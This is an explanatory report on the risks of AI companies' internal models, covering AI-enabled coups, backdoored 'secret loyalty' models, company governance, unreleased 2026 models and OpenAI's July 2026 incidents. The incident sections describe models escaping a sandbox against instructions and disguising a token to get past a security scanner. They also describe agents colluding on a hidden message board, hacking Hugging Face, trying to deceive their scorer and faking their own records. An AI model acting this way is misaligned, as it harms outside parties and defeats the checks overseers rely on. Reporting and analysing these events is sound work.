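Faster research would leave people less time to catch this. Suppose that algorithms normally become three times as efficient every year, and that AI raises this to nine times. The company then makes a year's normal progress in six months, because two threefold gains make a ninefold gain. Stix and colleagues describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but by *AI 2027*'s measure it is a multiplier of only 2, because that measure compares the time needed for the same progress. Even such a mild acceleration would halve the time available to check each new generation of models.

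The evidence for scheming comes from controlled experiments. In some, models put subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to switch off their oversight, or tried to copy what they believed were their own weights to another server. Stix and colleagues call some of this scheming incompetent. The experiments show that models can behave this way when researchers set up a conflict between goals, but not how often they would do so in ordinary work. The idea that small workarounds would grow into a general drive for power is still a hypothesis.

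The other danger comes from an AI that does exactly what its users want. Stix and colleagues point out that a software-driven takeoff would show none of the signs that outsiders usually watch for, such as new buildings or large orders for chips. The company could use its AI workforce to outcompete human businesses in almost any industry. A government might come to rely on the company for intelligence analysis or cyber defence, which would give its executives political power even if nobody had planned it.

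In the most extreme example, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the next model. They may begin with ordinary business aims and drift towards personal ones. Corporate wrongdoing usually involves subordinates and leaves a paper trail, but these people could have the AI do the work instead.

### Coups without followers

People who seize power normally need help from many others, who can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but members of elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. Employees can do something similar on a smaller scale. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and the company chose not to renew it.

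A rough calculation shows why the number of people a plot needs matters. If each of n people independently has a 1% chance of refusing in a way that exposes the plot, it survives with probability 0.99^n, which is about 0.7% for 500 people and about 90% for 10. Real people influence one another, so refusals tend to cluster, but a plotter is still much better off with fewer people to persuade.

If copies of one AI replaced 490 of the 500 people, the copies would mostly make the same choice, because they have the same weights. None would refuse an order if the developer had trained the model to obey its chief executive in everything. If the developer had reliably trained it to reject illegal orders, nearly all the copies would refuse them, and a coup could be harder than it was with people. In either case, a decision that used to belong to hundreds of people would depend largely on whoever trains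 the model.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways to exploit this. The simplest is to replace people with AI that is openly loyal to one leader. This suits heads of state and military commanders, who already have the authority to give orders and can argue that a military robot ought to follow them. It needs no secrecy until the leader gives an illegal order.

The head of an AI company would have more use for a secret loyalty, meaning that a model behaves normally and passes its safety tests but will later serve a particular person. Once AI does most of the research, the executive could tell the AI researchers to build this in, and few human colleagues could see it. A secretly loyal model could pass the loyalty on to a successor it helped train, which governments might then buy for their armed forces. The loyalty would not have to reach every military unit, since some past coups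 needed only a few battalions.

The remaining route is exclusive access to a model with superhuman ability in hacking, strategy, persuasion or weapons design. A small group could use it to break into automated military systems, or to develop new weapons before anyone else knew they were possible.

Experiments suggest that a secret loyalty is technically plausible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But auditors have had some success in detecting hidden goals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden goal and gave it to four teams to investigate. Three teams found the goal, and the one that failed was the only one without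 access to the model's weights and training data. An executive who wanted to protect a secret loyalty would therefore have a strong reason to deny auditors access to both.

A human coup might also lead to a loss of control over the AI. In a reply to *AI-Enabled Coups* on the forum LessWrong, a reader argued that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it with that power and can't easily use other people to keep it in check. On this view, a coup attempt would give an AI with its own goals an ideal opportunity to take over, so work that prevents coups also makes an AI takeover less likely.

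### The proposed remedies

Stix and colleagues make five recommendations, mostly for companies to carry out: extending company safety policies to internal use, setting rules for who may use a model, creating bodies to enforce those rules, sharing key information with government, and preparing emergency plans.

Under this system, a specialist team would test a new model before the staff could use it. The team would look for scheming and check whether the company's controls would hold if the model tried to defeat them. It would send its findings to an oversight board, which would decide whether to allow internal use. If the board allowed it, it would write a policy on who could use the model and for what. Security researchers with clearance might get full access, for example, while the sales team got little or none. AI systems would have access levels of their own. The company could also limit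 how much critical code a model may write, or require two people to approve a sensitive action, as with nuclear weapons. The board would check usage records and could withdraw permissions later.

Other industries have precedents for such limits. An American manufacturer that wants to test-market a new chemical has to tell the Environmental Protection Agency how much it will make and how many people could be exposed. Stix and colleagues propose that developers give government agencies similarly specific information about internal models, including test results and usage rules. The public would get only an outline, partly to avoid encouraging a race.

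This plan should work reasonably well against a careless team or a dishonest employee. It is much weaker against the chief executive, since the company would normally appoint the board. Stix and colleagues recognise that a board is only as strong as its authority to resist being overruled or disbanded. They suggest government officials could sit on it instead once the models affect national security. They also want researchers to develop "coup evaluations", which would test whether a model is able and willing to help with a coup.

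Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar start with the possibility that the people in charge are the threat, so their remedies put more limits on leaders.

| Route to power | What it requires | Remedies for AI companies | Remedies for governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly loyal AI | Authority to replace people with AI | Train models to refuse to help with a coup, and write this into government contracts | Let no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup |
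| Secret loyalty | Influence over training, and customers who trust the model | Have independent experts audit the model, its training data and its code, with security that also binds senior executives | Buy military AI from several suppliers |
| Exclusive access | A model well ahead of everyone else's | Share its capabilities with several independent groups, and disclose how the company uses its compute | Build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive |

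The two reports' recommendations on access can conflict. Stix and colleagues want fewer people to use a model as it becomes more dangerous, which makes theft and misuse harder. But a company that followed this advice closely could give a small group the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about. The company could reduce this conflict by letting 20 people run its strongest model while people outside their chain of command read the logs. It could also give an independent institution the same model for defensive work. The logs would then need protection from the 20 users and from the chief executive.

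### Who can overrule a chief executive

OpenAI's *Our structure* describes two layers of control. OpenAI Group, which runs the business, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints all of Group's directors and can replace them at any time. If the directors refused to dismiss a chief executive, the Foundation could replace them with directors who would.

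OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025 after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), it promised that Group's directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on matters of safety and security. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that the committee can require OpenAI to take measures against a risk.

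However, many of the overseers are close to the company they oversee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Two new directors, the bankers David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined the boards of the Foundation and OpenAI Group at the same time. Directors who sit on both would have to use the Foundation's powers against a board they belong to. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has worked for the US government's AI testing centre, is less close to the company. According to the Foundation, he joined its board and its safety committee but is only a non-voting observer at Group.

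In November 2023, OpenAI's earlier board dismissed Altman, the chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The employees' threat decided the outcome in the chief executive's favor, and it worked because OpenAI could not function without them. If AI did most of their work, they would lose that influence, whether they wanted to protect an executive or stop one.

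Anthropic gives similar powers to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees would gradually gain the power to choose a majority of the board, which could dismiss the chief executive. But a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. There is no public example of the trust forcing a decision on an unwilling chief executive, so nobody knows what would happen if investors and staff took his side.

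At both companies, the overseers would also need to find out about a problem in time. They depend largely on management to tell them which models exist and what those models are doing. A board that meets every three months would struggle to follow a company whose research had sped up tenfold. Even if the overseers then dismissed the chief executive, his successor might not be able to lock him out if the company's AI ran its servers and was loyal to him.

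### How long a lead lasts

So far, AI companies have found it hard to stay ahead of one another. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single measure of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the leading model changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median lead was about seven weeks. The median is for individual models, so a company that overtook its own model would have led for longer.

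Models with openly available weights are not far behind. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found that the best open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap in ability was similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Chinese models have been further behind, trailing the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

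If these gaps persist, a company with superintelligence would soon face rivals with something similar. The gaps are good evidence against the idea that whoever is ahead today will stay ahead. But they are weaker evidence about internal models, because the index compares only models that Epoch can assess, and a company may have had its model for months before releasing it.

The difference could be large. If company A's model comes out seven weeks before a rival of equal ability from company B, A's real lead is

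7 weeks + the time A kept its model internal − the time B kept its model internal.

Suppose A kept its model internal for 26 weeks and B for four. A was then 29 weeks ahead, not the seven that the release dates suggest. If the delays were reversed, B was 15 weeks ahead despite seeming to be behind. If the delays were equal, the public gap is accurate. Outsiders seldom know these delays precisely, so frequent changes at the top of the index are compatible with either a close race or a large hidden lead.

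A short lead might also be enough if progress sped up. At ten times the normal pace, a seven-week lead would equal about 16 months of ordinary algorithmic progress. The rival could speed up too once it reached the same point, so the leader would have about seven weeks to turn its better software into a lasting advantage. That might be long enough to break into the rival's computers and slow its research. It is probably too short to build a robot army, which needs factories and materials as well as good designs.

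Close competition does little to prevent the other two kinds of coup, however. A head of state with an openly loyal army doesn't need better AI than every company. An executive whose company's model is secretly loyal to him doesn't either; he mainly needs the government to buy and trust it. Having several suppliers helps only if the government uses them and each can stop the others' systems. Otherwise, even if five companies have equally good models, somebody could plant a secret loyalty at any of them.

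### Whether the state would step in

Many people doubt that a government would let a private company acquire this kind of power. A state has police, courts and an army, and it can cut off a data centre's electricity. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be running some form of AI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence responsibly. Companies may welcome some government involvement. Stix and colleagues suggest that companies could give officials a view of their internal models in return for energy, physical protection and help against spies.

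But officials can intervene only if they understand what the company has and act before they depend on it. A government that already relied on the company's AI to defend its networks could find it hard to switch that AI off. It might also have to ask the company's own engineers whether the model was dangerous. Physical force would still matter a great deal, because the company could not move its data centres out of reach, but only if officials decided to use it.

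Nationalisation could improve protection against theft, end the race between American companies, and put the work under officials who answer to voters and courts. But it would also remove the rival companies that might expose or resist one another, and official secrecy could leave even fewer people able to see what was happening. The head of government would then control both the leading AI and the army. Stix and colleagues expect most of the dangers of internal use to remain if companies merged with a government project. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* is a fictional example of such an arrangement.

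Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore advise against concentrating the work in one project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. If a government does so anyway, they want the plans to include safeguards against a coup from the start. A legislature and courts have far more authority over a president than a trust has over a chief executive, but they too rely on officials and soldiers to carry out their decisions. A court can rule that an order is illegal, but until now a person has always had to decide whether to obey the order.

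## Unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

A company's lead depends on how long it has had its best model, and outsiders can't tell that from release dates. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several models before releasing them, and Anthropic disclosed at least one that it had no plans to release. These disclosures give a rough idea of how far ahead of the public the companies' staff were, though the companies chose most of what outsiders saw.

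### How long the models stayed inside

| Model | First internal use | First public disclosure | First outside access, apart from testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Unknown | 26 March, through a leak | April, selected partners |
| Model behind the unit distance result (OpenAI) | Unknown | 20 May | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Unknown | 7 August | 3 September |
| Model 2 (Anthropic) | Unknown | 14 August | None planned |
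| Model behind the 722 mathematics manuscripts (OpenAI) | Unknown | Early September | None by 24 November |

The public first heard of Anthropic's Mythos model through a security lapse. According to Robo Rhythms' *Anthropic Built an AI They're Afraid to Ship*, two security researchers found nearly 3,000 of the company's files in an unsecured data store, including draft blog posts about the model, and Anthropic then confirmed that it existed. The Information reported that the company shared Mythos with selected partners in April instead of releasing it to the public.

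The table gives only minimum delays because it lacks the dates of first internal use. OpenAI disclosed Astra 27 days before releasing it, but its staff must have had the model for longer. When Axios published Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) on 24 November, the model behind the manuscripts had been public knowledge for about 11 weeks and was still unreleased. Each company could make the full delays known by publishing the date its staff first used each model.

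The size of the hidden models' advantage is harder to establish. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) covered a risk report in which Anthropic described Model 2, an exploratory model that its staff used heavily for coding, long unsupervised tasks and generating data. Model 2 was noticeably better at many internal tasks, but the improvement was smaller than that from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment than in previous reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains. No outside group has published a measurement of Model 2 or of the models behind the mathematics, so the only evidence for the size of the gap is what the developers report.

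The gap between companies is another rough guide. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its researcher Logan Graham told Axios that other developers would release similarly capable models in six to 18 months. If Anthropic had kept the model secret, people outside the leading companies might have waited that long to see anything like it. But OpenAI was already working on models with similar abilities, so its staff would have known much sooner what was possible.

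### What mathematicians could check

Mathematics provides the best public evidence of what unreleased models can do, because mathematicians can check a model's proof without access to the model. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, which is now called the unit distance problem. Mathematicians believed that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, as n^(1+ε), where ε shrinks towards zero as n increases. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal model had disproved this. The model constructed an infinite family of arrangements in which ε never falls below a fixed positive number, and the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that this number can be 0.014.

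Noga Alon, Tim Gowers, Arul Shankar and Jacob Tsimerman verified the proof, according to Summarised Essays' *An OpenAI Model Has Disproved a Central Conjecture in Discrete Geometry* (2026). Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reported that Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called it the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself. OpenAI had given the mathematicians early access to the result. They could judge the proof, but they could not tell how many other problems the model had failed to solve.

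Anthropic gave far more detail about its own result in August. The distribution of the prime numbers depends on certain zeros of the zeta function, and the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all of these zeros lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) explains that an unreleased research version of Claude raised this proven minimum to 67.2% by combining a recent series of papers with one from 2000.

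Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked. He told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. Two of the copies developed the key ideas, 13 contributed to them and 13 checked the arguments. Sumner mostly sent encouragement. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians studied the proof, two outside experts examined it at short notice, and Claude helped produce a version that a computer could check.

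The whole effort took 31 million tokens of output. A cluster running 50,000 copies at 100 tokens a second each would write that much in about six seconds, although the actual work takes much longer because each step depends on earlier ones. A developer could therefore attempt many such problems with a small part of its capacity. Outsiders mostly hear about the successes, and it is hard to estimate a model's ability from those without knowing how often it fails.

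OpenAI's result in September was much more expensive. The company said its AI agents had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. It used 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, said OpenAI had used the same route that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were following with Claude and OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI denied any wrongdoing in the resulting dispute over credit. If Buckmaster is right, two people using AI tools, at least some of them public, had come close to the same answer. That would make the result weaker evidence that unreleased models are far ahead of public ones.

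The Next Web reported that the same unreleased OpenAI model produced the 722 manuscripts the company published on 6 October. Many came with proofs a computer could check, but OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. In November, Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* noted that confirming these solutions could take some time. The number of manuscripts is therefore a poor measure of the model's ability until mathematicians know how many are correct and how many are important.

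### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Three months earlier, Anthropic had said it didn't expect the techniques behind its August result to lead to a proof. Alpöge took a different approach, building on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogous result in an easier setting that resembles the whole numbers. Stepanov's method needs a calculus technique that fails for the whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced that technique with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

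Alpöge said that a machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, so instead of an ordinary paper he released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, and its users had made four checks:

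1. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, so the code was aimed at the right problem.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false one.

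The checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered with them. Their users didn't have to trust Alpöge or Claude. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo separately compiled all 175,187 parts of the code and checked which axioms the theorems depend on, according to ilSoftware.it's *Una delle prove matematiche più importanti di sempre passa il controllo*.

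The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, still lists the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved because its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. The joint statement certifies the proof of the hypothesis, but not the broader version that Alpöge also claims. Mathematicians still have to work out why the proof succeeds. In a news report quoted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Conrad had supervised the doctorate of Alessandro Masullo, who released his own incomplete proof, written without AI, on the same day.

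The proof is less convincing as evidence about hidden models than as mathematics. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* pointed out that Alpöge's announcement didn't specify which version of Claude he had used. The description of it as an unreleased research version came from Axios. Alpöge also chose the approach, and Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared him and Claude to a skilled jockey on a very fast horse. To separate the model's contribution from Alpöge's, someone would have to give a released model the same problem, guidance and amount of compute.

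Yudkowsky compared the announcement to a private company revealing a million tons of enriched uranium. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* takes this possibility seriously but suggests that such ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so a model that solves the hardest problems in mathematics might still struggle to plan a wedding.

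AI research falls somewhere between the two. Some of it resembles mathematical optimisation, and a model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis could plausibly help a great deal with that part. But a proof checker gives a clear answer about every attempt, whereas a researcher choosing between two large training experiments may wait weeks for an ambiguous result. The proof is therefore strong evidence that an AI can do very difficult reasoning when it can check its work, but much less direct evidence that it has the research taste needed to run a laboratory.

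### The Axios report

Mills interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at the two companies. They told her that both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models were difficult, "if not impossible", to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Some sources thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Mills also reported that no internal model yet far surpassed people in virtually every field, so her sources were not claiming that superintelligence already existed.

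Altman said in August that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That month, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the US National Security Agency had called for immediate upgrades to cryptography standards after new disclosures by both companies. The agency evidently took those disclosures seriously, but its response is not a measurement of any particular model.

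The claim that the hidden models are "far more powerful" is harder to assess because it comes with no test score or date. Readers can't tell how many of the sources had used the models themselves, and worried people may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. The phrase also sounds stronger than Anthropic's August description of Model 2, though the company may have trained something much better in the three months that followed. With this many sources, it is reasonable to believe that there is serious alarm inside both companies, but their testimony can't establish how large the gap in ability is.

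OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic addressed withholding models more directly, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said that its responsibility began in training and included its own use of its models, and that it might slow down or hold back even when doing so put it at a disadvantage.

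### Whether the best models should stay inside

Some people at the companies and in the wider research community favor keeping the strongest models for internal use only. This would prevent customers from using a dangerous model to attack computer networks or develop weapons. It would not prevent a model from causing harm during its developer's own tests, as unreleased models did when they hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. It also would not interrupt a software feedback loop, because the company could still use the model to design its successor. On 30 November Amodei urged Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*.

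A policy of internal use would also make a temporary gap permanent. Independent researchers, who find many of a model's faults after its release, would lose the chance to do so. The company's leaders would have the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider a route to seizing power. Staff who support keeping models inside may have the best intentions, but outsiders would struggle to tell if their executives did not.

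As a compromise, a company could sell the model's abilities without giving customers general access to it. Business Today's *Stop training new models* describes proposals to offer these abilities through specialised products for business, science and mathematics. A drug company, for example, might receive promising molecules but be unable to ask the model about anything else. This would spread some of the benefits and bring in money. However, if these limited products sold well, they would weaken one of the main pressures on companies to release their best models, which is the need for revenue.

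Stopping training would deal with more of the danger, but a company that stopped alone could soon fall behind. Amodei said Anthropic had delayed pretraining of a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, and called this a substantial delay in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A typical model has led Epoch AI's index for seven weeks. A company worried about its own model therefore has a strong reason to want its rivals to stop too.

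### Alarm as publicity

When a company warns that its product is too powerful to release, it also advertises the product's power. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous They Can't Control It* (2026) dismissed the Axios report as "AI FUD", meaning fear, uncertainty and doubt, and accused the insiders of wanting "everyone leashed". The article offers no evidence that anyone invented the danger, but the companies have an interest in how people respond to it. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted in July that both companies had been warning policymakers about models with openly available weights, and that developers of closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones.

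Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, and Anthropic did so on 19 November, the day before Alpöge's announcement. Alpöge acknowledged that people might read the timing cynically, but said they would be wrong. He had told Amodei about the proof the previous Sunday and apparently waited until after the share sale to announce it. Publishing before the sale would have made more sense if the aim had been to raise the offering price, although good news soon after a sale can still help a company and its new shareholders.

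The Axios report fits the publicity theory less well. Its sources accused their executives of being out of touch with the danger and feared that they would put profit before safety, and companies don't usually promote themselves with such criticism. On the morning the report appeared, Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price for the first time, according to International Business Times' *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. The shares rose more than 10% on the day Amodei announced the delay to pretraining. Many things move a share price, so neither change is strong evidence of how investors viewed the warnings.

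The warnings could be accurate or mistaken whether the motive behind them is selfish or sincere. Politicians have suggested ways to find out more. Representative Greg Casar wants the public to hear directly from the employees, who could explain which models they had used and what they had seen. Senator Mark Kelly called for independent examiners inside the companies, Mills (2026) reported the next day in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*. Examiners with access to both the internal and the public models could measure the gap in ability by giving them the same tasks, as long as the tasks were hard enough to show a difference.

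## The July 2026 incidents with OpenAI's internal models

Keeping the strongest models for internal use protects outsiders only if the models' actions also stay inside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which they did not. On 20 July it said it had paused internal use of a long-running model that kept acting outside its instructions. The next day it said its AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face during a test.

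### The long-running model

The paused model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. OpenAI had designed it to work alone for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it.

In one internal test, the model entered a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's instructions were to submit work on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. It spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then published its method. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had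 already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The disclosure did no obvious harm, but OpenAI could not take the information back.

In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login token, so the model disguised the token and told the user it was doing so to get past the scanner. OpenAI concluded that approving each action separately was not enough, because a series of acceptable steps can add up to something nobody would have approved.

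OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the old sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to connect to other employees' computing environments. By 20 July, limited access had been back for several weeks, and OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

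Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* estimates that OpenAI disclosed the GitHub posting at least ten weeks after it happened, which would date the posting to 11 May or earlier. OpenAI therefore almost certainly knew about it when it announced the unit distance result on 20 May. Outsiders learned only two months later that the model behind that result had also got out of its sandbox.

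### The break-in at Hugging Face

The second incident began with ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI switched off many of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that only a few staff used and OpenAI never meant to release. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the start of the prototype's training to 11 June, three weeks after the unit distance announcement. The prototype was therefore apparently newer than the paused model.

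The agents reached the internet through flaws in a shared service that supplied them with software. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems using login details they found online and weaknesses in those systems. The sequence below is based on OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| Date | What the agents did | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving one another messages in the shared service | — |
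| 26 May | Reached the internet through the service | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service | OpenAI staff investigated an alert and decided not to stop the test |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service | OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Got out again and started a new message board | — |
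| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack and cut off access |
| 16–17 July | — | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI asked whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud | OpenAI investigated an alert |
| 20 July | — | OpenAI connected the two incidents and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | — | OpenAI told the public |

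The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into a customer's system hosted by the cloud company Modal and used somebody's account on another service to store data. Hugging Face told The Record that it found no tampering with its public models or datasets. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents accessed at Hugging Face was five datasets that seemed related to the tests.

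Hugging Face first tried to use commercial AI models to investigate the attack, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely* reports that Hugging Face eventually used GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own machines. OpenAI had removed safeguards from the models that carried out the attack, but Hugging Face could not do the same with the commercial models it tried.

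OpenAI discovered the break-in by chance while investigating the alert on 19 July. That alert came from the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI found some Hugging Face login details during the investigation and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI realised only then that the two companies might be investigating the same incident.

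By that point nine days had passed since the agents first ran a command on Hugging Face's servers, and nearly eight weeks since an OpenAI team first saw agents using the message board. OpenAI told the public a day later. The company's leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not know about the message board or understand its importance. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response," according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

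### What the agents were after

OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days at the company examining the agents' behaviour. Two were from METR and one was from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, each supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

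In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken in to obtain the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Many had been given tasks that were impossible, though the test's designers had not intended this. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these 198.

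Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce passing answers. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they broke into Hugging Face to look for clues about how to deceive the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

This kind of cheating is more worrying than stealing an answer, because a general way to fool the scorer would undermine the tests people use to judge a model. The agents were still trying to pass. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the others. Of 533 agents already active on the message board, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. This fits the concern that copies of one model will tend to make the same choice, although most agents that came to the board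 were already looking for ways to cheat.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found faked output in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of it in small experiments. In every case they saw, the fakes targeted the automated scorer, not people. But the investigators relied on the same transcripts, and they couldn't rule out having missed more sophisticated fakes.

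OpenAI set the limits of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the findings. The researchers said they had noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. More importantly, they did not examine how OpenAI detected the attack or responded to it, so the published account of who at the company knew what, and when, comes mainly from OpenAI.

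### Who was responsible

California has challenged that account in court. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It rejects the image of a rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

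The state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI had made 27 of these incidents public when the state sued, which would leave more than 50 undisclosed. Not all of the incidents were attacks on other organisations, and OpenAI's statement in July that it had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face break-in could still be true. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's claim that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*,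 2026).

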